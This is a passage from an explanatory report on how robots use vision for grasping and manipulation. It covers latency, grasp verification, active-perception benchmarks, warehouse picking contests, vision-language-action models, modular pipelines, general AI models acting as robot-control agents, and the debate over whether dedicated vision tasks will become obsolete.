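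This explains why a camera in the finger made the LEGO robot described earlier so tolerant of bad calibration. But the desired view still has to be right. If someone knocks the wrist camera 2 degrees to one side, a robot that centres the glass perfectly in the image will be 3.5 mm off at a distance of 10 cm.

The idea predates affordable hardware for it. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks compares the two-finger grippers he used at Stanford in the 1970s with those his company Rethink Robotics sold in the 2010s. The only difference he finds is that the newer gripper contains a camera for visual servoing. In the 1970s, a reasonably priced product could not include enough computing power to use one.

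Guiding the hand by sight tends to fail in the last few centimetres, because the fingers cover the object or the object fills the image. Many depth cameras also stop working at such short range. The robot then has to finish the movement from its last good view, or by touch.

### Moving objects and late images

A robot always acts on an old picture, because it takes time for the camera to expose and send the image, for the software to interpret it and for the arm to respond. If these steps together take 100 milliseconds, an object moving at 0.5 metres per second has shifted by 5 cm, more than six times the gripper's clearance on each side of the glass.

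The robot can aim ahead, but it needs a good estimate of the object's speed. Suppose each position measurement has an error of 3 mm and the camera takes 30 images a second. A speed calculated from two successive images is off by about 13 cm per second, which adds an error of 13 mm to the position predicted 100 milliseconds ahead. Fitting a line through ten images reduces that part of the error to about 1 mm. But ten images span a third of a second, so the robot will be slow to detect that the object has stopped or turned.

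Delay, including the time the vision software takes, also limits how fast visual servoing can correct an error on a still object. The robot responds to the error it saw a moment ago, some of which it has already corrected. For a gain of λ and a delay of τ seconds, the hand starts to overshoot when λτ exceeds about 0.37, and swings ever more widely when it exceeds 1.57. With a 100-millisecond delay, λ has to stay below 3.7 per second to avoid overshoot. With 200 milliseconds, the limit is half that.

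The pose estimators at the top of the BOP table are far too slow to run in this loop. The fast entry needs 0.7 seconds, during which the moving object travels 35 cm. Robots therefore search the whole image once and then track the object, starting from its previous pose and looking only for small changes. FoundationPose takes about a second to find an object but can then update the object's pose around 30 times a second. If a hand passes in front of the object, or the object moves too far between images, the robot has to search again.

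With tracking, robots can grasp some moving objects. In AnyGrasp, a robot arm caught robot fish swimming in a tank. Missing a fish does little harm, though, while a missed grasp at a waiter's tray could spill what is on it.

### Checking whether it worked

After the grasp, the robot needs to check whether it succeeded before going on. It can tell that it missed if its fingers close completely, but fingers that stop 70 mm apart could be holding the neighbouring glass. The robot can also compare camera images from before and after the grasp, use a scale to measure the weight removed, or, if it has a suction gripper, detect a leak from the air pressure.

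A fairly good check makes a mediocre grasp much more dependable. Suppose 80% of grasps succeed, and the check gives the right answer 95% of the time whether the grasp worked or not. When it reports success, the probability that the robot really holds the glass is

0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 98.7%

When the check reports a failure, it is wrong about one time in six. A false alarm after a grasp wastes a few seconds, but one after pouring could lead the robot to pour more into a full glass. A robot should therefore look from another angle before it repeats an action it can't undo.

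A second measurement adds little if it has the same error as the first. If a reflection caused the error, measuring weight or air pressure, or viewing the object from the other side, is unlikely to repeat it.

### Looking for what is missing

In a home, a robot often has to open a drawer or turn a bottle around before it can see what it needs. In their review of active visual perception, Li and colleagues count a movement as active perception only if the robot chooses it partly for what it will reveal and then uses what it sees, so a camera that follows a fixed path on every run doesn't qualify, however many views it collects.

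A benchmark published in September 2026 tests this ability. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveArena*, built 35 simulated tasks that a robot can't solve from its first view, and eight real ones for a humanoid with two arms and a movable head and torso. They label the real tasks with four capabilities:

- Search: turning the head or torso to examine different parts of the workspace.
- Interact: moving containers or objects to reveal what they hide.
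- Focus: bringing the camera or the object closer to read a fine detail.
- Track: keeping a moving target in view.

People recorded 640 successful runs of the real tasks, an average of 80 per task, to train four controllers. π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, has no memory of earlier images. SaPaVe controls its viewpoint separately from its arms, and MemER stores selected images. The benchmark's own model receives up to 12 past images along with the current one. Each controller made 20 attempts at each task.

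| Task | Capabilities | π0.5 | SaPaVe | MemER | ActiveArena model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen in a cloth bag | Search, interact | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Peach in one of two drawers | Search, interact | 30% | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Grape in one of three drawers | Search, interact | 35% | 40% | 45% | 70% |
| Glue stick in a bag or drawer | Search, interact | 25% | 25% | 40% | 65% |
| Screwdriver among clutter | Search, interact | 25% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
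| Banana in a drawer, with other fruit about | Search, interact | 25% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| The XL one of two similar T-shirts | Search, interact, focus | 0% | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Passing a bottle between moving players | Search, interact, track | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | | 24% | 24% | 34% | 56% |

In the first seven tasks the robot also had to find a basket and put the object in it. The two tasks that required focusing or tracking were the hardest for every controller, but there was only one of each kind, so something else may have made them hard. All the controllers had trained on the same eight tasks they were tested on, and the experimenters moved the target by only about 5 cm between attempts. An average of 56% under those conditions falls far short of what a robot would need to find a pen in an unfamiliar kitchen.

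The simulated tasks help to explain the failures. The best model succeeded in 63% of runs in scenes like those in its training, and in 48% when the researchers changed the backgrounds and lighting and added clutter. Without past images, its success rate in the changed scenes fell to 6%. In one task the robot had to pick up a grey block, look at the coloured patch on its back and place the block on the pad that matched the patch. π0.5 did not retain the colour once the patch was out of sight, and kept returning to inspect it. Storing an image at regular intervals worked much better than storing one whenever the model signalled that a new stage had begun, because the signal was often late or wrong.

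A version that could not move its camera succeeded in 6 of 1,750 runs in familiar scenes, as expected, since the designers had spread the objects so that no single view covered them. When the version that could look around failed in the changed scenes, it had missed a relevant object altogether in only 3% of cases. In 90% of them, everything relevant was in view at the end. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning and movement are now the main bottleneck. Some of the failures with everything in view could still be visual, since the robot can misjudge an object's position or misread its label.

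### Picking from Amazon's shelves

Amazon's picking contests were the best public test of whether all these steps worked together. In the first contest, held in Seattle in 2015, each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 listed items out of 12 shelf compartments. Teams knew the 25 possible items in advance, including books, a packet of biscuits and a black wire-mesh pencil cup.

The winner, a team from the Technical University of Berlin, scored 148 points out of 190 and picked 10 of the 12 items. MIT came second with 88 points, the third team had 35, and half of the 26 teams scored nothing. The organisers estimated that the best robot sorted about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate, while a person could sort about 400 an hour with hardly any errors.

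Vision was one cause of failure among several. Shiny wrapping left gaps in the depth maps, and the compartments were dark and narrow. The mesh cup was hard to measure, and suction could not hold it because air came through the mesh. Some teams lost because of software faults, or because their arms could not get into a compartment without bumping the shelf.

A team from Delft won both parts of the 2016 contest, picking items from shelves and stowing them there. Its robot managed about 100 items an hour and still failed on roughly one in six. In 2017 Amazon made recognition harder by giving teams half of the items only shortly before each run. An Australian team won the final with 272 points, ahead of a team from Bonn with 235. The Australian robot, Cartman, hung from a frame, could switch between suction and two fingers, and used scales to check what it had picked. The team photographed each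 new item a few times and briefly retrained its recognition network. MIT and Princeton won that year's stowing task with a robot that reversed the usual order of recognizing an item and then grasping it. The robot grasped whatever looked easiest, then held it up to cameras and compared it with product photographs.

Warehouse robots have since gone much further. By 2023 Amazon's Robin arms were lifting up to 5 million packages a day out of mixed piles. Packages are easier to pick up than loose goods, and Brooks notes that soft packaging and suction cups have evolved together, so that the bags delivered to homes are now among the easiest things for a robot to grab.

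Robots took longer to handle loose goods. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot that stows items in crowded fabric pockets and picks them out. It uses cameras to choose a space and force sensors as it pushes other items aside. The company said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the item types in its warehouses and would call a person for the rest. Amazon's engineers reported that it had stowed more than 500,000 items at about the speed of human workers.

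### Cloth, cables, liquids and tight fits

A towel is harder for a robot to perceive than a rigid object like a kettle, because it can crumple in countless ways and its folds hide most of its surface. Robots deal with this by rearranging the towel until it is easy to see. In 2010 a robot in Berkeley picked up towels and turned them in front of its cameras until it found two corners, then folded them. It succeeded with all 50 towels in the main test, taking almost 25 minutes per towel on average. By 2022 another system folded garments in under two minutes, with 93% success.

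Cloth is hard to describe, but small errors in handling it matter little. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that 1 to 3 cm of precision is enough for folding towels and that a camera can show whether the grip is good. A man's shirt with one sleeve inside out is much harder, because the robot has to reach into a part it can't see.

Cables pose the same difficulties as cloth and are also very thin. From a metre away, a cable 5 mm thick is 3 or 4 pixels wide in the example camera's image, and a depth camera may miss it. Where two cables cross, the robot also has to work out which lies on top, or it may pull a knot tighter.

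To pour a liquid accurately, a robot needs to see its level, but water is nearly invisible. A group at the University of Washington trained a network to mark the pixels that showed water. To label the training images, the group heated the water and also filmed it with a thermal camera. The robot then poured using an ordinary camera and missed the requested amount by 38 ml on average. That is accurate enough for a drink, but a kitchen scale would work better for a recipe.

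Fitting a plug into a socket may leave a few tenths of a millimetre to spare. From 10 cm away, one pixel of the example camera's image covers 0.14 mm, so a sharp close-up can show the misalignment. Vision helps less once the parts touch. If the arm acts like a spring with a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, pressing 0.2 mm too far produces 4 newtons, about the weight of a full drinks can, but shifts the image by little more than a pixel. A softer arm makes the same error harmless, and since the 1970s factories have used flexible mounts that let a slightly misplaced peg slide into its hole.

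The fingers usually hide the points where they touch an object. When a glass begins to slip, it moves only a fraction of a millimetre at first, and the fingertip that should grip harder blocks the camera's view of that movement.

### Whether sight is enough

In his September 2025 essay, Brooks argues that robots that learn from images alone will not overcome such problems. At the time, the companies Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids on videos of people at work.

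Brooks argues that earlier successes of machine learning relied on existing ways of capturing information for people. Programs that turn speech into text use a processed form of sound that engineers designed for telephone networks to keep what a listener needs. Image recognition and language models also build on ways of recording pictures and words for people who are somewhere else. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, which people can't yet record, store and replay. A project that collects only video therefore leaves out data that Brooks considers essential to dexterity.

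To show how much people rely on touch, he cites work from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. In one of the laboratory's videos, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

The experiment shows how much people depend on touch, but it is weaker evidence about robots. The woman did light the match, and she had spent only a few minutes without feeling in her fingertips after a lifetime of practice with it. A robot that never had touch can learn from the start to use what it sees. But she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, so a robot with only cameras would be worse off than she was.

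Robots have done several precise tasks without touch sensors. The clearest example is Physical Intelligence's robot, which turned a key in a lock using only cameras. Holson, who set that challenge, had estimated from videos that learned controllers were precise to 1 to 3 cm, while a keyhole allows an error of about a millimetre. In 2023 ALOHA, a low-cost robot with two arms, learned from 50 demonstrations to put a battery into a remote control and succeeded in 96% of attempts. The people who demonstrated the task controlled the arms by hand but felt no contact forces from the robot, so they too had to judge the fit by eye.

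ALOHA also shows the limits of guiding the hand by sight. It threaded a Velcro cable tie through the tie's small loop in only 20% of attempts. Its developers blamed the images, in which the black tie took up few pixels and hardly stood out from the background. A better camera might therefore have helped as much as a sense of touch.

Surgeons have operated through da Vinci robots since about 2000. For more than two decades they had almost no feeling of force, but they could still stitch tissue by judging the tension from how the thread and tissue moved. The maker added force feedback to a model introduced in 2024 and reported that it reduced the force on tissue by up to 43% in tests, so people relying on sight had been pressing harder than they needed to.

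Brooks's strongest claim, that visual data alone can't be enough to learn dexterity, therefore looks too broad. Cameras are enough for many precise tasks when the contact is visible, the parts give a little and the robot can try again. His case is stronger where the contact is hidden or too much force does damage, as when a hand feels for a pen at the bottom of a bag or grips a slipping glass. No one has shown a camera-only robot that can do a wide range of such tasks in unfamiliar places. Brooks has a stake in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, but Amazon's engineers also chose to add force sensors to Vulcan.

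Researchers are beginning to collect the data he says is missing. In a project at MIT, a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own. The robot hand copies their finger movements, and its touch sensors record each contact.

Some touch sensors are cameras. A GelSight sensor films the back of a soft gel pad in the fingertip, and the dents in the gel show the shape of whatever presses on it and whether it is slipping. Another robot at MIT used two such fingertips to slide its grip along a loose headphone cable until it reached the plug, then pushed the plug into its socket.

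## Vision inside learned robot controllers

Depth maps, outlines and poses are useful to a robot only once it turns them into movement. A vision-language-action model handles everything in a single network, while a modular system uses a chain of separate programs. In a third approach, called an agent, a general-purpose AI model that can also answer questions and write software chooses when to look, what to measure and where to move the arm.

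### One network from images to movements

Physical Intelligence makes a widely used family of vision-language-action models, the π series. The first, π0, appeared in October 2024, and its successors work in much the same way.

Software first shrinks each camera image to 224 by 224 pixels. An image encoder divides the image into 256 squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. The words of the instruction become lists of numbers too. All the lists pass through the layers of a language model already trained on pictures and text from the web. In each layer the lists can influence one another, so the word "cup" can affect how the network processes the squares that show a cup.

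A smaller network, called the action expert, then generates the next 50 movement commands, enough for about a second. It starts with random numbers in place of the commands, *A*, and corrects them in ten steps:

new A = old A + 0.1 × v

Here *v* is the network's output, given the old *A*, the processed images and words, and the positions of the robot's joints. For training, engineers mix the commands recorded in a human demonstration with random numbers, then adjust the weights so that *v* points from the random numbers towards the recorded commands. A network that produced the commands in one step would tend to average the demonstrations. If half the demonstrators reached round the left of a jug and half round the right, the averaged path would run into the jug. With ten corrections from a random start, the commands can settle on a path round one side.

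On a desktop graphics card, π0 took 73 milliseconds to turn images from three cameras into actions. Most of its robots then moved for half a second before using new images. An object moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 centimetres in that time, so the method works best when objects stay still.

Shrinking the images also loses detail. If the camera has a field of view of 70 degrees and the image is 224 pixels wide, a cupboard handle 12 mm thick is about 1 pixel wide from 2 m away, 4 pixels wide from half a metre and 19 pixels wide from 10 cm. This is one reason these robots have cameras on their wrists. π0.6, from November 2025, uses images 448 pixels wide, which doubles the handle's width in pixels at each distance.

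The network neither receives nor produces a depth map, so it has to estimate distance from the colour images. If the hand stops short of a cup, engineers can't easily tell whether the network got the distance wrong or aimed the hand at something else.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested how well such a network worked in new places. Its π0.5 model controlled wheeled robots with two arms and four cameras. The model first used all four cameras to write the next step as a short phrase, such as "pick up the plate", and then used the front and wrist cameras to generate the movements.

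The company had recorded about 400 hours of household work by such robots in around 100 homes. These recordings were a small part of the training data. In the first stage, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and web images paired with questions and answers.

The robots then went to three homes that had supplied no training data. In all three, they could put dishes in a sink, put things away in drawers, collect laundry and make beds, but not reliably. Some of the problems were visual. Unfamiliar drawer handles caused trouble, and a robot wiping up a spill could block the camera's view of it with its own arm.

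In a separate experiment, Physical Intelligence trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations and scored how far each one got through chores in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Scores rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 did about as well as one that had also trained in the test rooms, so the unfamiliar look of a room was probably no longer the main obstacle. However, the chores were familiar, and the score gave credit for unfinished work. Leaving out the web data made little difference to these chores, but it made the robot worse at finding kinds of objects missing from the robot data.

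### A chain of separate vision programs

TiPToP, a modular system that researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania released in March 2026, looks at the scene only once, before the arm moves. It works in five steps:

1. A stereo camera on the wrist takes a pair of images. A learned stereo network turns them into a depth map, and the program converts this into a point cloud in the arm's own coordinates.
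2. A second network proposes grasps all over the point cloud, without knowing which object is which.
3. Meanwhile, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 draws a box around each object in the image and translates the instruction into a goal, such as On(crackers, tray).
4. SAM 2, a forerunner of SAM 3, turns the boxes into outlines. The program uses these to cut the point cloud into objects, gives each one a solid shape and assigns each grasp to the nearest object.
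5. A planner lists possible sequences of picking and placing. For each sequence it adjusts many candidate versions at once until some of them are within reach and free of collisions. It then calculates the arm's path, and the arm follows that path without looking again.

In one scene, a drinks can stood in front of a packet of crackers. Every plan that went straight to the packet hit the can, so the planner chose a longer sequence that moved the can first, a step nobody had programmed for the scene.

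*TiPToP* compares its system with π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 trained on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same type of arm. π0.5-DROID used one image from a wrist camera and one from an external camera, without depth. Both systems received the same instructions and starting positions.

| Type of scene | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| One object to move, no clutter | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
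| Irrelevant objects nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instruction needs interpreting, such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All scenes | 98 of 165 (59%) | 55 of 165 (33%) |

The developers ran some of these trials themselves, and on their robot the result was 28 successes in 40 trials against 9. The gap was smaller but still clear in the 15 scenes that an outside team ran on its own robot, at 42 successes in 75 trials against 27.

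TiPToP failed all ten times at putting a simulated banana in a bin, because it represents objects as simple solid shapes, which fill in the banana's curve. π0.5-DROID, a learned model that uses no explicit shapes, succeeded nine times. It also did better at moving red cubes to a plate, succeeding in all 5 trials while TiPToP succeeded in 1, because π0.5-DROID could try again after a cube slipped. TiPToP does not look again after a grasp, so if the cube slips, it continues with an empty hand.

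TiPToP handled camera changes better than a learned model did. On *MolmoSpaces*, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, it picked up objects in 48 to 50% of episodes in three versions of one test. The best vision-language-action model not trained on the benchmark's own data scored 47 to 48% in two of them, but 30% in the version with randomised cameras. A modular system such as TiPToP uses the camera's measured position in its calculations, so it can account for a new position. A learned model may rely on the views in its training data.

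### Agents that operate a robot like software

For years, general-purpose models could plan a robot's tasks but could not control its arm. A model might plan for the robot to fetch a cloth, while other software handled the reaching and grasping. In 2026, general-purpose models began to set the hand's positions themselves.

VIA, which Stanford researchers first released in July 2026, lets a model control a robot through an interface like that of design software. The model takes a screenshot of the scene with a virtual gripper drawn over it. It can mark a point with a crosshair to check its location, get the distance to it, and move or turn the virtual gripper. After each change it gets a new picture, while the real arm stays still. Once the virtual gripper is in the right place, the model sends the real one there, looks at the result and chooses the next position.

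Hu and colleagues tested six models on six simulated tasks, ten times each, with no robot training. Success ranged from 38% with a mid-sized OpenAI model to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The hardest task was to balance two blocks side by side on a third, with about 8 mm of room for error. Astra did it every time, but no other model succeeded in more than four of its ten attempts.

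Another test removed the virtual gripper, so the models had to name a position and move there immediately. Most did much worse, but Astra still succeeded 93% of the time. The preview had mainly made up for the weaker models' poor spatial judgement.

In the real-room tests, the models worked from flat camera images but could request the distance to a point, and a learned stereo program supplied depth for the wrist camera. With Astra in control, the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at five tasks, including folding a towel and wiping a mark off a table. The hand hid the mark during wiping, so Astra moved the hand aside every few strokes to check. The one failure may have been visual, since the robot reached for a lamp's silver stem instead of its silver pull chain. The observed success rate was 96%, but with only 25 trials, the true rate could be as low as about 80%.

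### What AMP1 can do without

The most thorough experiments on what an agent needs to see come from Apple. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, November 2026) describes AMP1, software that lets a general model control a robot by writing short Python programs. The model writes code to fetch a camera image, measure a distance or render the scene from another angle, and looks at the output. It then writes code that moves the hand through a series of positions, and looks again. AMP1 supplies no ready-made skills for grasping or placing.

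The full version of AMP1 also includes vision tools that combine the depth maps from all the cameras into one point cloud, divide it into objects and track them as they move. The researchers removed these tools one at a time in tests with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, with ten episodes per task.

| What the model had | Success | Calls to the model per episode |
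|---|---|---|
| Images, calibration, depth and vision tools | 82.8% | 34.8 |
| Images, calibration and depth | 81.9% | 38.7 |
| Images and calibration | 81.1% | 46.3 |
| Images only | 75.8% | 53.5 |
| Written descriptions of the images | 36.8% | not given |

The differences between the first three rows are small enough to be chance. Losing depth had little effect on success because the model calculated distances itself. It zoomed in on the same point in two camera views and calculated where the two lines of sight crossed, as in stereo vision. But this took more steps, and the robot spent longer standing still.

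The model also had no camera calibration, so it first had to estimate its camera's position. It moved the wrist to several known positions, took a picture at each and matched distinctive points between the pictures. It then looked for the focal length, image centre and camera position that best explained how the points had shifted. Visual SLAM solves a similar problem to find the camera's movement, but here the arm's joint sensors supplied the movement and the camera's properties were unknown.

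The number of cameras mattered even less. When the model had the vision tools and depth, success was 82.8% with all the cameras, 80.8% with only the fixed ones and 80.0% with only the wrist camera. A wrist camera close to the table shows little of the scene, so the model began by pulling the arm back to see more, a form of active perception that nobody had instructed it to use.

Weaker models could not compensate in this way. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, succeeded in 51.6% of episodes with every aid and 10.7% with images alone. It made hardly any more calls as it lost information, whereas Opus 5.5 worked longer.

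A second copy of the same model looked at the images and wrote the descriptions, which leave out details like whether the fingers line up with the sides of a cup. Earlier work on robot-controlling agents had recommended text over images, so the result may depend on how well the model interprets images.

Agents can still struggle when they start with images alone. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, AMP1 had neither depth nor calibration and succeeded in only 26.4% of first attempts. Practice raised this to 84.1% on new layouts, compared with 68.9% for the best system on the public leaderboard. The model itself did not change, but AMP1 kept notes and code from up to 48 practice episodes per task. After each episode it was told only whether it had succeeded. One task was to stand a mahjong tile at the end of a row. AMP1 enlarged the final images of a failed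 attempt and a successful one, and discovered that the tile had to be the right way up. Success on that task rose from 10% to 100%.

### Real trials and slow hands

Bagherieh and colleagues also ran AMP1 on a real arm, with two cameras at the sides and one on the wrist. They compared it with π0.5 and with FLUX 3 Action, a world action model (a network that predicts future video along with the robot's movements). They designed 12 tasks and gave each system nine attempts at each task.

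| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and banana into a bowl | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| All the lemons and the orange onto a plate | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| All the tools except the hammer into a bin | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Cover each cube with a cup, then uncover the yellow one | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| An upturned bowl onto a plate | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
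| All 12 tasks | 30 of 108 | 49 of 108 | 104 of 108 |

AMP1's model could restart the arm after a collision stopped it, an advantage unrelated to vision, whereas a stop ended the trial for the other two. Without restarts, AMP1 succeeded in 94 trials, still almost twice as many as FLUX. AMP1 also had depth and calibration data, which the other two did not use. The simulated results suggest that the depth and calibration data explain little of the gap, because Opus 5.5 with images alone far outperformed both learned models on the same benchmark.

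The learned models often picked up the wrong object, including the hammer they were supposed to leave. Some of these errors probably came from misunderstanding the request rather than misrecognizing the object. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer in simulation but kept the scenes the same, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.2% and FLUX's from 42.9% to 28.4%. AMP1's fell by at most three percentage points.

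AMP1's weakness is speed. Its successful trials took 280 seconds on average, with 69 seconds of arm movement and 211 of computation. π0.5 took 62 seconds and FLUX 44, although they succeeded mainly at the easier tasks. AMP1 also can't change a movement once it has started, so a rolling or slipping object may be gone by the time AMP1 looks again. TiPToP needed only about 7 seconds to interpret a simple scene and plan, because each of its programs does one narrow job.

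Astra is slow in the same way, pausing for seconds at a time, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. One researcher interviewed for the article thinks a single large model could eventually do both reasoning and movement. Another expects robots to keep a small local model, because a large one reacts too slowly to sudden changes and cannot run on board if the internet connection fails.

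Some of the delay comes from how the model's commands reach the robot. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test by the company Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With new software that let Astra adjust the speed and send several commands at once, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still slow, and successes rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10.

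General and specialised models also differ in which tasks they do well. When Astra briefly led the RoboDojo leaderboard, it did best on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It did poorly on tasks that required precision, such as putting tubes into a rack, and the best specialised models outperformed it on these. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that a few more precision tasks in the benchmark might have put another model first.

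These agents are improving so quickly that older results are a poor guide to what they can do. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reported that none of 12 leading models could match human-written robot programs in a single attempt. AMP1, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon, later succeeded in all 700 episodes of a set of simulated tasks on which human-written programs had succeeded 82.6% of the time. The conditions differed, because the earlier models had to write a whole program in advance, while AMP1's model could look at the result of each movement before choosing the next.

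### A humanoid that could not load the washing

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave nine general models control of a simulated humanoid in November. The robot, a Unitree G1, had three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model wrote code to direct it, and a separate program kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and could save notes. They then made ten scored attempts at each task, in scenes with different layouts and lighting.

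GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine models got full marks for crossing a warehouse without disturbing the packages. Astra also got full marks on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. If full marks mean ten successes in ten attempts, those four tasks account for 40 of its successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six.

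Most problems occurred when the robot had to grasp something. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together placed five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. In a separate trial with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once.

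The robot's view may be part of the problem. A head camera shows the room well, but it is some distance from the fingertips, and the hands can block its view of what they are about to touch. Yet AMP1 lost only two points without its wrist camera, so the view is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AMP1 had a two-finger gripper, which only opens and closes, while a three-fingered hand requires many joints to move together.

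### Are separate vision tasks becoming obsolete?

For decades researchers have divided computer vision into tasks such as estimating depth, outlining objects and tracking points, each with its own benchmarks. In early 2026 Vincent Sitzmann, an assistant professor at MIT, argued in an essay that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". The essay draws on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight into a problem. Sitzmann regards depth maps, outlines and even three-dimensional models as products of such insight. He expects vision to become part of systems that learn to perceive and act together.

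The basis for this would be a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will look as events unfold. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, describes an early attempt by Sitzmann's group. Given a picture of a desk and a request to pick up a mug, a network generates a video of a person doing it. Software then tracks the hand and maps its path onto a robot. Sitzmann acknowledges large gaps. A world model outputs pixels, which do not control a robot, and it has a short memory, so a mountain in a generated landscape may be gone when the viewer turns back.

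In Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), the head of a vision laboratory replies that action is only one purpose of vision. Engineers use it to measure parts, film-makers to create effects and biologists to study animal behaviour. The laboratory head also argues that three-dimensional shape is a real property of objects, which software can measure as a hospital scanner does, and not a human invention like a rule of grammar. But they concede that many tasks once thought fundamental are turning out to be unnecessary, and call on researchers to re-examine their assumptions about tasks, data and methods.

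The robot experiments support Sitzmann on one important point, that human-designed parts help less as the general model gets stronger, as the bitter lesson predicts. π0.5 did household chores in new homes without producing a depth map or an outline. AMP1's tools for dividing a scene into objects raised Opus 5.5's success rate by less than a percentage point. Bagherieh and colleagues also gave 13 models ready-made routines for grasping and placing. The six weakest models improved, one of them by 17.6 points, while the four strongest got worse, by up to 7.5 points, partly because the routines hid failures that the models could have seen and corrected.

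The experiments do not yet favour the kind of system Sitzmann proposes. World action models are the closest to it, and one of them, FLUX 3 Action, succeeded in fewer than half of the real trials. On *MolmoSpaces*, the best world action model that had not trained on the benchmark's own data scored 37.8%, while TiPToP, a chain of separate programs, scored 46.1%. The most successful controller was a general model that had not been trained to control robots. But Sitzmann was describing changes over the next decade, so these results show only that they had not happened by late 2026.

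General models have so far taken over the choice of what to measure, but they still rely on measurement. When Opus 5.5 had no depth map, it matched points between images and calculated their three-dimensional positions, much as a vision engineer would have done. In Sitzmann's own demonstration, the robot can copy the generated video only because software tracks the hand, which is a traditional vision task.

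That fits the Brown reply's view of shape as something to measure, although AMP1's results also show that a robot can do this without a depth sensor. The reply also claims that networks learn from less data in three dimensions than in two, but none of the robot experiments compared the two kinds of training data. The reply compares under a million 3D models with billions of photographs, but one 3D model contains far more information than one photograph, and some of the networks it cites had first trained on ordinary images.

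The reply's argument about hands is stronger. According to the reply, combined systems may be enough for navigation and simple picking and placing, but it is doubtful that two-dimensional video contains enough information about contact to teach a robot the dexterity of a human hand. A two-finger gripper could do almost everything that AMP1, VIA and TiPToP did. The humanoid had more fingers but could not load a dishwasher. Its controllers were general models that had not been trained for the task, so the test doesn't show whether three-dimensional data or a sense of touch would have helped.

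Robot builders have reasons to keep separate vision programs even where these no longer raise the success rate. With depth, calibration and the vision tools, Opus 5.5 needed 35% fewer calls per episode than with images alone, which saves time and money. Their explicit results also make faults easier to find. TiPToP's developers could trace each failure to a particular program and replace it, whereas fixing a failure in π0.5 would require collecting more data and training again.

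## How far vision limits whole tasks

Robots can now measure depth, name objects and follow moving targets well enough for many single movements, but they still can't do most household jobs reliably. Better vision would prevent some of the failures, but not those that happen because the gripper is too wide, the software has misunderstood the request or the robot has never practised anything similar.

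### What robots could do in February 2026

Rivière and Denain rated how well robots could do 14 jobs from start to finish, five of them industrial, six household and three in navigation. For each job they looked at reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer (success with objects, places or tasks not in the training data). They judged whichever robot did the job best, whatever its shape, but excluded robots that follow a script or are controlled by a person. They drew on published results, company demonstrations and interviews, and did not run their own trials.

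| Level | What it means | Jobs at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, limited in area or scope | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
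| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the job | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots were more than 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%.

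Results for laundry depend heavily on what the robot is folding. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a success rate of 99.4%. Physical Intelligence reported 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person. DYNA's robots had also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients, but towels vary little. A Physical Intelligence robot provided better evidence for household use by folding 50 items it had not handled before, in a home that was also new to it.

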